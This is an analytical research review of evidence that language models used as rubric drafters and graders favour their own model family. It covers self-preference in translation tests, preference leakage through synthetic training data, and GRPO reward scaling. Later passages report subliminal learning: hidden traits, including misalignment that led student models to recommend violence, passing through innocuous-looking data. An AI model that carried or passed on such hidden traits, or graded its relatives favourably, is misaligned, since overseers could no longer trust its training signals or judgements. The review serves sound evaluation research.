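The translation tests by Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring a family advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo), and all three models translated every passage into English. The researchers ranked the three translations of each passage from best to worst and calculated

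$$\text{bias}_i=\theta_{i,i}-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_{i,j}$$

Here *θ<sub>i,j</sub>* is the average rank of model *i*'s translations on model *j*'s test. A negative value means a model ranks better on its own test than on its rivals' tests. The measure resembles the drafter effect but uses passages instead of criteria.

Each model came first on the test it had written when it also graded that test. The table shows the average ranks, where lower is better.

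| Author and grader of the test | Gemini's translations | GPT's translations | Claude's translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Gemini's average rank was 1.22 on its own test and 1.48 on the other two, an improvement of 0.26 places. Some of that could come from Gemini's grading, so Xu and colleagues scored the translations again with MetricX-QE, a separate program that judges a translation without a reference. They also had the models grade translations of human-written passages. The next table gives each model's improvement in places.

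| Model | Wrote the test, MetricX-QE scored it | Wrote and graded the test | Graded human-written passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.124 | 0.261 | 0.302 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.239 | 0.294 | 0.443 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.093 | 0.550 | 0.303 |

When the separate program did the scoring, GPT kept about four-fifths of its advantage and Claude kept about a sixth. An independent grader would therefore have removed most of Claude's bias but little of GPT's.

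Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing a test and the bias from grading it compound. Every model did gain more when it both wrote and graded the test than when it only wrote it. But Gemini and GPT gained even more from grading human-written passages than from both writing and grading the test. The comparison is inexact because the passages differed, but it gives no reason to expect the two biases simply to add up.

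The researchers propose two reasons why a model benefits from writing the test. The first is that it avoids what it can't do. The original instructions required a reference translation with each passage, which encourages a model to choose passages it can translate. When the instructions required only the passage, Gemini's error score on Bemba rose from 2.73 to 8.49, although GPT's rose only from 4.76 to 5.33. The bias persisted with these harder passages, so avoidance isn't the whole explanation.

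The second explanation is that each model writes in habitual patterns that it then handles well. In the Bemba and Aymara texts, Gemini got stuck repeating phrases in 22 per cent of passages, GPT in 6 per cent and Claude in none. Gemini was better than the other models at turning its own broken passages into normal English. To test this explanation, the researchers used MetricX-QE as the scorer and compared the 50 passages most similar to the authoring model's other texts with the 50 least similar. From the most similar passages to the least similar, the advantage fell from 0.240 to 0.170 places for Gemini and from 0.296 to 0.195 for GPT, while Claude's advantage of 0.205 became a disadvantage of 0.045.

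The effect of familiar patterns in translation is a poor guide to what happens with rubrics. Familiar wording can help a translator because it works directly on the passage, but a model answering a question usually doesn't see the rubric. Most rubrics in this research are also in English, which these models write fluently. When the researchers reversed the direction of translation so that the models wrote English passages, no model's advantage exceeded 0.15 places, and several did slightly worse on their own tests.

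Avoidance transfers more easily to rubric writing. A drafter might leave out a demanding criterion because it wouldn't think to meet it in its own answer. Models from its family would then lose no points for failing to meet that criterion, and a rival that met it would gain none. The translation results make this plausible, but they can't show how often it happens when models write criteria.

Reference answers are another parallel. In *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote mathematics and language tests with answer keys. The researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group, then compared this ratio on the model's own test with its ratio on a human-written test. The ratio was higher on the models' own tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language.

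Wrong answers in the answer key were the main cause of the bias. A model that puts a mistake in the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and so earns a mark for it. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of the bias in mathematics to wrong keys, 18 per cent to the choice of questions and 15 per cent to their style. For language, wrong keys accounted for 80 per cent.

In a rubric, the reference answer serves as the answer key, and choosing the criteria is closer to choosing the questions. A developer who worries about a GPT drafter should therefore also check who wrote the reference answer. But these tests had correct answers. In medical advice or fiction, a drafter has more freedom to decide what counts as good, so its choice of criteria could matter more than its factual mistakes.

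### Different rubrics need not favour their authors

Different models write different rubrics. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five models wrote criteria for judging text and then applied them. For dialogue, GPT-4o and Llama both listed relevance, coherence and engagement. GPT-4o also listed creativity, depth, humour and politeness, while Llama added fluency and understanding of context. If GPT models are funnier than Llama models, the humour criterion would help the GPT models.

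The GER-Eval study's main measurements are narrower than the survey by Chen and colleagues suggests. The study tested whether a model using its own criteria gave similar scores when it was given worked examples and when it wasn't, and whether different graders gave similar scores when they used the same rubric.

Agreement between graders depended heavily on the task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's dialogue criteria and from 0.40 to 0.78 for GPT-4o's. On summaries of biomedical papers, no criterion from either drafter exceeded 0.20. The difficulty of the summaries probably explains much of the low agreement. When the same models graded them with human-written criteria, no model's scores correlated above 0.30 with human scores.

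These results do not show that a rubric favours models from its drafter's family. The texts came from existing datasets, and Siro and colleagues did not compare scores by the family of the model that wrote each text. Disagreement between graders does not imply such an advantage either, since two graders could disagree about the humour of every reply and still give GPT and Llama the same average score.

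The wording of a criterion can predict a grader's verdict without the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small classifier on HealthBench criteria and the grader's pass or fail verdicts, without showing it any answers. It predicted new verdicts better than chance, with some scores on standard measures above 0.8. The researchers found a similar pattern with rubrics for research reports.

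One explanation is that some criteria are easier to meet than others. Most answers to a medical question might advise seeing a doctor, while few might give a particular dose. A classifier could learn this from wording alone. Clinicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so the result can't reflect a drafter's preference for its own model family.

Even with model-written criteria, a predictable verdict would not by itself favour either model family. If the grader passes every answer on a two-point criterion, both families gain two points and the gap between them stays the same.

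Bagaria and colleagues also found that their grader, the small Qwen2.5-7B, often gave the same verdict after changes that should have reversed it. When they replaced answers written to meet a criterion with answers written to violate it, the verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs. When they reversed the criterion instead, the verdict changed for 17 per cent of Gemma's answers and 32 per cent of Llama's. Another model made these changes, so errors in them may explain some of the failures. But a grader that gives similar verdicts regardless of the rubric would tend to hide any effect of who wrote it.

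The same method could help find a family advantage. The researchers trained a separate classifier on the verdicts for each answering model. They could compare the classifiers' predictions for each criterion to identify criteria that Gemma's answers pass more often than Llama's. They could then check whether Gemma models write such criteria more often than other drafters.

### What model-written rubrics lack

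The best evidence on the quality of drafted rubrics is RubricBench, in which Zhang and colleagues had graders choose between the answers in 1,147 pairs. The table shows how often each grader, using a human-written rubric, its own rubric, or no rubric, chose the answer that people preferred.

| Grader | Human rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | No rubric (%) | Human minus own (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
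| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 52.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 40.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 56.4 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 38.8 | 27.1 |

The gap is about 27 percentage points, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as 27 per cent. DeepSeek's rise from 57.8 to 84.9 is a relative increase of 47 per cent. All the graders except DeepSeek gained less than 7 points from their own rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 per cent with only two human-written criteria per prompt, far more than with the full rubric it wrote itself.

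The human rubrics also covered requirements that a prompt only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. The models more often added criteria that the task didn't need. In a sample, 18 per cent of the model-written criteria received the lowest rating for necessity, compared with 10 per cent of the human ones. The models were also worse at matching strictness to importance, with a correlation of 0.13 between the two ratings, compared with 0.31 for the human criteria.

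All the families tested seem to share most of this shortfall. Models from four developers gained 22 to 28 points from human rubrics. Each model graded with the rubric it wrote, so the table doesn't vary the rubric writer and the grader separately. But with human rubrics, six of the seven graders were within 3 points of one another, which suggests that differences in grading ability matter less than the rubric.

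Rubrics with similar average scores can omit different things. A GPT rubric might omit the need for rest breaks and a Gemini rubric the need for accessible routes, and both would lose the same number of points. The researchers could check for this by having each grader apply the other models' rubrics and seeing which pairs of answers it then judged differently. They would also have to sort the answers by the model family that wrote them, because a rubric can be inaccurate without favouring any family.

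The experiment by Skalnes and colleagues also suggests that the three drafters share a weakness. The researchers had Terra edit answers to meet drafted criteria they had failed, one criterion at a time. For each drafter, 82 to 87 per cent of these edits earned no additional credit under the physicians' rubric. Drafted and expert rubrics matched much more closely on what makes an answer worse. When Terra edited its answers to fail every criterion in a drafted rubric, the answers no longer met 55 to 70 per cent of the physicians' criteria they had originally met.

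Rubrics written by the same model can also vary greatly in quality. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two small graders, one from Tulu3-8B and one from Qwen3-8B, and gave them rubrics that the original models had written. GPT-5 rated each rubric, and the researchers selected 300 pairs of answers for which a model had written at least one good rubric and one poor one.

| Grader | No rubric (%) | Random rubric (%) | Good rubric (%) | Poor rubric (%) |
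|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

A random rubric made little difference, but graders did about 11 or 12 points worse with a poor one. The size of these effects is partly a result of the method, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so a good rating already implied that the rubric would help. The results still show that a grader can do worse with a self-written rubric than with none. A researcher who compared one GPT rubric with one Claude rubric could easily mistake a bad draft for a difference between model families.

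Rubrics from a more capable model outside the grader's family can help more than rubrics from a model within it. On four benchmarks, the Tulu grader, which belongs to the Llama family, averaged 55.0 per cent accuracy without a rubric, 52.8 with rubrics from its own base model and 70.4 with rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B. The Qwen grader gained only 3.7 points from Qwen3-32B's rubrics, though it had less room to improve. For accuracy, at least, the rubric writer's ability seems to matter more than whether it shares a family with the grader.

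### A fully crossed experiment

A researcher could measure the drafter effect directly by using three model families, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, each as drafter, grader and answering model. That gives 27 combinations for every prompt. The drafters should see only the prompt, because a reference answer or sample answers would bring in the preferences of whichever model wrote them. Physicians or other experts should write a fourth set of rubrics for comparison.

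The expert rubrics would help show which drafter is responsible for an effect. If GPT's lead over Claude is 4 points under a GPT rubric and 1 point under a Claude rubric, either rubric could be the unusual one. If the lead is 1.5 points under the experts' rubric, the GPT rubric raised it by 2.5 points and the Claude rubric lowered it by only 0.5.

With three families, the researcher can calculate how much better or worse each family does under each drafter than its general quality would predict:

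$$I_{d,a}=\bar{s}_{d,a}-\bar{s}_{d}-\bar{s}_{a}+\bar{s}$$

Here *s̄<sub>d,a</sub>* is the average score of family *a*'s answers under family *d*'s rubrics. Subtracting *s̄<sub>d</sub>*, the average for that drafter, removes the effect of its strictness. Subtracting *s̄<sub>a</sub>*, the average for that family's answers, removes the effect of their quality, and adding the overall average *s̄* corrects for having subtracted it twice. Family favouritism would appear as positive values where *d* and *a* are the same. By the same calculation on the ranks in the translation table, where lower is better, Gemini, GPT and Claude ranked 0.18, 0.27 and 0.29 places better than expected on their own tests, respectively.

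A positive value could also come from a rubric that spreads scores more widely. Suppose GPT gives the best answers and also writes the most demanding rubrics. All three families might score about 90 under a lenient rubric, but 80, 70 and 60 under GPT's. GPT's lead would then grow under its own rubric even if every criterion were fair. The researcher should repeat the analysis with ranks and check whether GPT's rubrics also widen the gap between Claude and Gemini.

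Vague criteria leave room for a grader's own favouritism, so the researcher should also compare results across all three graders. Human verdicts would guard against a mistake that all three graders share.

Such an experiment is feasible. If the effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points, about 800 prompts would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 3 points. With ten criteria per rubric, the 27 combinations would require 216,000 verdicts, about as many as Pombal and colleagues analysed in their HealthBench regression. Each model should draft several rubrics for some of the prompts, to measure chance variation.

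A first estimate might need no new grading, because *GenRubric* and Skalnes and colleagues both have scores for eight models' answers under several drafters' rubrics. Sorting those scores by family would show whether, for example, Claude's answers ranked higher under Claude's rubrics than under GPT's. In *GenRubric*, a Qwen model graded everything, so the cleanest comparison would leave out the four Qwen models' answers and use those from GPT, Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek.

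## How preferences pass to a trained model through synthetic data

Sorting answers by model family assumes that each model writes like its own family. Preference leakage can make that assumption wrong, because a GPT grader may favor the answers of a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers. Li and colleagues formally defined this effect and measured its size.

### What counts as leakage

Their definition involves a generator *G*, which writes example answers, a student, which trains on them, and a grader *J*, which scores the student's own answers *y*. Leakage occurs when

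$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_J(y)\mid G\sim J\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[S_{J'}(y)\mid G\nsim J'\big]$$

*S<sub>J</sub>*(*y*) is the score that grader *J* gives to answer *y*, and ∼ means that two models are related. *J*′ is an unrelated grader that judges quality about as well as *J*. The inequality means that the related grader gives the student's answers a higher average score than *J*′ does. A related grader that was generous to every model would also satisfy the inequality. The experiments avoid this problem by having graders compare two students, so a grader can't favor both at once.

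A generator and a grader are related if they are the same model, if one inherits from the other, or if they belong to the same model family.

Inheritance matters for rubrics because developers also use synthetic data to train the models that draft them. By this definition, the Qwen drafter and grader that learned from DeepSeek-V4-Flash are also relatives of DeepSeek, so a developer who used them as independent checks on a DeepSeek model would be mistaken.

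### The experiment and its score

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, producing six students. They used base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training might have included other models' answers. They then compared students built on the same base model, using 500 questions from the benchmark Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0. The three models that wrote the training answers also graded the students' answers.

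The leakage score measures how much more often each grader picks its own student than the other grader does. For graders *i* and *j*, it is

$$\text{PLS}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w_i(i)-\bar{w}(i)}{\bar{w}(i)}+\frac{w_j(j)-\bar{w}(j)}{\bar{w}(j)}\right]$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>*(*i*) is the win rate that grader *i* gives its own student, and *w̄*(*i*) is that student's average win rate across the two graders.

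If grader *i* gives students *i* and *j* win rates of 60 and 40 per cent, and grader *j* gives them 45 and 55 per cent, student *i* averages 52.5 per cent and student *j* averages 47.5 per cent. Each student's win rate from its own grader is 7.5 points above its average. That is 14.3 per cent of the average for student *i* and 15.8 per cent for student *j*. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, about 15 per cent.

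The score matches the 15-point gap between the graders only because the students are almost equally good. If grader *i* gave its student a win rate of 95 per cent and grader *j* gave that student 85, the gap would be 10 points but the score would be 28 per cent, because 10 points is large relative to the weaker student's low win rate. Scores for different pairs of students are therefore not strictly comparable.

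Ties also inflate some leakage scores. Arena-Hard allows ties, but the score counts only outright wins. When the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini were compared on Arena-Hard, GPT-4o chose its own student in 38.4 per cent of comparisons and declared 34.6 per cent ties. Gemini chose GPT-4o's student in 18.2 per cent and declared 39.8 per cent ties. The published leakage score for this pair is 28.7 per cent, but it would be 17.7 per cent if each tie counted as half a win for both students. The pair's score on AlpacaEval, where the published results contain no ties, is 18.4 per cent. The treatment of ties therefore explains nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks for this pair, although Li and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard shows more leakage because its questions are harder.

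### How much leaks

The table shows the published scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. It includes a later set of experiments that added Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Generators, also used as graders | Mistral-7B students (%) | Qwen-2.5-14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4 | 11.7 |
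| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5 | 0.9 |

Leakage also persisted through a second round of training. Li and colleagues had the trained Mistral students write new answers, then trained fresh Mistral models on those. With GPT-4o and Gemini as graders, the leakage score was 19.3 per cent with the original prompts and 22.3 per cent with new ones, compared with 23.6 per cent for students trained directly on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini. The new students had never trained on anything GPT-4o or Gemini wrote, so a developer who checked only the immediate source of the training data would have missed the connection.

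Replacing the graders with relatives of the generators reduced the score much more. It was 8.9 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the generators, and 2.8 per cent with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in architecture and training data. But the older models are also weaker graders, and a grader that often guesses will split its votes evenly, which brings the score towards zero. Poor grading could therefore have contributed to the 2.8 per cent figure, along with the older models' more distant relation to the generators.

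When Li and colleagues mixed the generators' answers with human-written answers or answers from many models, leakage rose with the generators' share of the data. They found no threshold below which it disappeared.

In Li and colleagues' breakdown by topic, mathematics had the lowest score, 7.7 per cent, because definite answers gave graders less scope for favouritism. Writing had 21.0 per cent. Programming had the highest score, 31.4 per cent, even though programs can be tested. This may be because the graders read the code without running it.

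There is some evidence of leakage outside controlled experiments. Three Vicuna models trained on GPT output ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model as its grader, than on LMArena, which uses human votes. This evidence is weak because it covers only three models and the two rankings differ in many other ways.

### Why one pair shows nothing

GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, yet their score is close to zero. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues proposed that GPT-4o favours Llama models and that Llama's students benefit as a result. Their comparison with human judgements suggests a different explanation. Three annotators compared the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and the table shows their majority verdicts alongside those of the three graders. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons the first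 student won.

| Students compared | People | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0 | 58.4 | 40.2 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o's against Llama's | 62.0 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 72.1 |
| Llama's against Gemini's | 36.0 | 46.0 | 17.1 | 39.0 |

When GPT-4o's student faced Llama's, all three graders favoured GPT-4o's student more than people did. People gave Llama's student 38 per cent, GPT-4o gave it 32 per cent, and Llama gave it 28 per cent. The score compares the two graders only with each other, so a preference they share cancels out, and a score near zero doesn't show that either grader is fair.

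The Llama grader's lack of favouritism also explains why the Llama and Claude pair has a leakage score near zero. The high score for Llama and Gemini comes from Gemini's grading, since Llama gave its own student a lower win rate than GPT-4o did. On the full AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4o gave Llama's Mistral student a 43.1 per cent win rate against Gemini's student, while Llama gave it 39.5 per cent and Gemini gave it 22.6 per cent.

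The reason GPT-4o and Llama agree is less clear. They may have been trained on similar data, or Llama's answers may have too little distinctive style for a student to learn. The Arena-Hard result is also less certain than it appears, because Llama declared many more ties than GPT-4o when judging the Qwen students. Counting ties as half-wins would raise that score from 1.0 to 8.5 per cent.

### Bias or a difference in taste

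A positive score doesn't by itself show that a grader is wrong, just as a drafter effect doesn't show which rubric is wrong. If Gemini gives higher scores to long explanations and GPT-4o to short ones, each will favor its own student, and both grading preferences may be reasonable.

The score also differs from the definition because it compares a related grader with the rival student's own grader instead of an unrelated one. It therefore adds together two graders' preferences for their own students. Llama can serve as the unrelated grader for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 5.6 points more than Llama did, and Gemini gave its own 12.7 points more. These add up to the 18.3-point gap behind the score of 18.4 per cent.

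The human verdicts give similar results. Gemini scored its own student 13 points higher than people did when the opponent was GPT-4o's student, and 19 points higher when it was Llama's. GPT-4o exceeded the human figures for its own student by 5 and 6 points. With only 100 questions, chance could explain gaps as small as GPT-4o's, but is less likely to explain Gemini's. People also differed in their preferences, with annotators agreeing 79 per cent of the time on average. Overall, the results are fairly good evidence that Gemini 1.5 Flash overrated its own students. The evidence against GPT-4o is weaker, and there is almost none against Llama.

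### What the graders recognised

The graders could not reliably identify their own students' answers. When Li and colleagues showed them one answer and asked whether their student had written it, the graders were right between 41 and 53 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. When they had to pick their student's answer from two, GPT-4o was right 52 per cent of the time, Gemini 44 and Llama 30. Llama's result is far enough below chance to suggest that it could tell the answers apart but usually attributed the wrong one to its student.

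A small BERT model, trained on labelled examples, identified which of three student models had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. The graders received no labelled examples, so comparing them with BERT is not an equal test. Some of the favouritism came from style, since leakage fell for the affected pairs when Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style.

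### From copied answers to preference labels

In rubric training, the trained model usually learns from scores on its own answers instead of copying the drafter's text. Li and colleagues tested a setup closer to this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on human-written conversations. GPT-4o and Gemini then each labelled the better of two answers to every prompt, and the researchers trained a separate student on each model's labels. The leakage score was 5.2 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent when students were trained to copy whole answers. When the researchers instead put four of a generator's answers in an untrained student's prompt as examples, the score was −2.7 per cent.

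The figure is lower partly because a label contains far less information than an answer. A student that copies an answer can learn its headings, sentence length and favourite phrases, but from a label it learns only which of two answers to move towards. If both answers have headings, the student can't learn to use them from the label.

The 5.2 per cent figure is the average of 7.7 per cent on Arena-Hard and 2.7 per cent on AlpacaEval, and it comes from one base model and one pair of generators. Rewording the graders' instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Llama from −1.5 to 4.5 per cent, a change of 6 points. Leakage through labels is plausible, but an effect this small could depend on the wording of those instructions.

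It is also unclear whether all of it should count as leakage. Training on GPT-4o's preferences is supposed to produce answers that GPT-4o prefers, and if people prefer them too, the training has worked. The problem arises when GPT-4o rates the answers higher but they haven't improved by other standards. The leakage score doesn't measure whether they have.

Preference labels and rubric rewards both select among answers instead of supplying them. But a label is one model's overall verdict on two answers it has read, whereas a drafter often writes its criteria before any answers exist, and a different model may apply them. The labelling model in this DPO experiment was instructed to solve each problem itself and compare both answers with its own. The closest equivalent in a rubric pipeline is a drafter that works from its own reference answer.

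The training also differs, because DPO here used a fixed set of answer pairs, while reinforcement learning scores new answers after each update. This gives a small preference more chances to affect the model. The 5.2 per cent is therefore neither an estimate of how much preference would leak through a drafted rubric nor an upper limit on it.

A developer may also train a model first to copy answers from a relative of the drafter and then on the drafter's rubrics. The model then starts rubric training with habits that those rubrics may reward. Moonshot took some of K2.5's early example answers from K2, so both methods can occur in the same pipeline.

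### Hidden traits and shared starting points

A careful reader can notice style and formatting, but models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* and called it subliminal learning. They told a GPT-4.1 nano model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that broke the number format, then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

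More serious traits passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a GPT-4.1 model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects. They then had it write solutions to school mathematics problems and kept only correct solutions with no sign of misbehaviour. A student model trained on these gave misaligned answers, some recommending violence, to about 8 per cent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for the comparison students.

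The effect depended on the models' starting points. It appeared when teacher and student had the same base model, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share one. It did not reliably appear between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B. Cloud and colleagues also prove that a student which starts from the same weights as its teacher and imitates it will tend to follow the teacher's changes, whatever data it imitates. The simplest case shows why. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small step Δ. If the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is approximately *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ, where *J* describes how the outputs respond to the weights and *η* is the step size. The overlap between the two steps is

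$$\Delta^{\mathsf T}\big(\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore can't initially move against the teacher's change, and it usually moves partly in the same direction. This argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights.

Hidden transmission can't be the main cause of preference leakage in the experiments by Li and colleagues, because their Mistral and Qwen students had different base models from their generators. In those experiments, visible habits crossed between families. Hidden transmission is more relevant when one checkpoint fills several roles, as in EvoRubric, where the drafter, screener and trained model all began as the same Qwen3 model.

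Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. The dispute is hard to settle for GPT models, where the effect has been most reliable, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### From labels to rewards

In later studies, the teacher wrote none of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen2.5-7B model wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, graded the lists, and its preferred list was the one whose probability the instruction raised most. Training on these labels made the student more inclined towards the animal. Compared with a model trained on the same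 labels reversed, the student gave the animal a higher probability on 82 per cent of questions for cats and 96 per cent for lions, but only 52 per cent for pandas.

Those labels came from the grader's internal probabilities. When the grader instead read two lists and chose between them, as graders normally do, the figures were 0, 12 and 34 per cent, so the preference usually moved the wrong way. A grader with the preference trained into it did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats. Magistrali and colleagues also report that a second round of training can strengthen the effect. It did when the student copied the preferred lists, but with DPO the total effect shrank for all three animals.

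Traits may sometimes pass between models that don't share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that searches existing preference data for pairs in which an instruction, such as one to love an animal, most increases a model's preference for the chosen answer. Training on these pairs passes the trait to student models with different base models. Because the method selects the pairs deliberately, the result doesn't show whether an ordinary grader would pass on traits by accident.

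*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to rubric training because it uses GRPO. Small Llama and Qwen students wrote invented words or numbers, and the reward was the probability that a grader with a favourite animal assigned to the text. Kim and Choi compared each student with one whose grader favoured a different animal. Of the 46 combinations they tested, 17 showed transfer at their chosen standard of evidence, and one more fell just short. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent.

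Kim and Choi removed the difference between the graders' scores in two combinations and kept the rest of the reward. The transfer disappeared in both, which is good evidence that the trait passed through the scores. Keeping only the order of the eight scores in each group made no detectable difference in those combinations, so a grader can pass on a preference without giving precise scores.

Graders from the other family produced no detectable transfer, and neither did larger, 8-billion-parameter graders, including those from the student's own family. Hidden transmission therefore seems to depend more on a shared base model than on a shared developer. Replacing the grader with a larger model from the same family might prevent hidden transmission while leaving the family's visible habits in place.

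Kim and Choi also made graders prefer harsh or rude answers. In some cases the Qwen student's descriptions of its own manner shifted the same way, although it had written only numbers or invented words in training. Its preference between descriptions shifted by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi warn that such a trait "appears in no rubric", but their reward did not use a rubric.

Nobody appears to have shown subliminal learning through a rubric. It would be harder this way, because a grader that answers yes or no gives the same score to any two answers that meet the same criteria, so a hidden preference can affect the score only by changing a borderline verdict. It could affect a single overall mark more easily. A drafter has even less direct influence, since its criteria would have to reproduce its hidden ranking of the student's answers when another model applied them. A preference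 for headings can be written into the criteria, so a drafter is more likely to influence the trained model through visible habits.

The students that Li and colleagues trained would suit a test of that influence. GPT-4o and Gemini could each draft rubrics for the same questions, and a Claude model could use them to grade the Mistral students trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers. If the gap between the two students' scores shifted in favor of the student whose teacher drafted the rubrics, that would show that the preference had passed through the criteria.

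## What reinforcement learning does with a tilted rubric

A drafter's preference can change the trained model only through the rewards, and GRPO rescales those rewards before using them. It gives each answer in a prompt's group an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for answer *i*, *r̄* is the group's average reward, and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

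Suppose a model writes two answers like X, with headings and caveats, and two like Y, without them. Under family A's rubric, the answers like X each score 1.0 and the answers like Y each score 0.6. Under a milder rubric that gives only a twentieth of its points to such habits, the answers like X still score 1.0, but the answers like Y score 0.95.

| Rewards in the group | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages | Advantages without the division |
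|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.2, +0.2, −0.2, −0.2 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.025 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.025, +0.025, −0.025, −0.025 |

Both rubrics produce the same update because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A small but consistent tilt can therefore steer training when the answers are otherwise equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case from training a model to recommend items. If the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, an item named by one person can earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One such training run became unstable after about 850 steps. Another run, which also controlled length, did not, so the paper treats the problem as a worst case.

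The division also penalises departures from a habit. If 15 of 16 otherwise equal answers have headings, the one without them gets an advantage of −3.9 and the others get +0.26 each, no matter how few points headings are worth. If all 16 have headings, the criterion has no effect. A's rubric would therefore teach a model that uses headings half the time to use them more often. In a model from family A that nearly always uses them, it would mainly preserve the habit. A researcher who looked only for changes in the family's own model could miss the tilt.

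### What weakens a small tilt

Answers usually differ in other ways too. If other criteria add variation unrelated to headings, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 0.05 lead produces an average advantage of about 0.12 instead of 1. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, only 5.8 per cent of pairs of medical answers and 20.6 per cent of pairs of science answers earned exactly equal rewards in groups of eight, so a slight preference would seldom decide the order of two answers by itself. But in Kim and Choi's experiments, the hidden preference accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variance and still changed the student slightly.

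Random grading errors weaken a tilt in the same way. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) calculates how often such errors turn a positive advantage into a negative one. With 16 answers and grading errors of about 0.1, an answer that should score 0.025 above average would get a positive advantage only 60 per cent of the time. But random errors largely cancel out over thousands of prompts, while a preference for headings shifts scores in the same direction each time.

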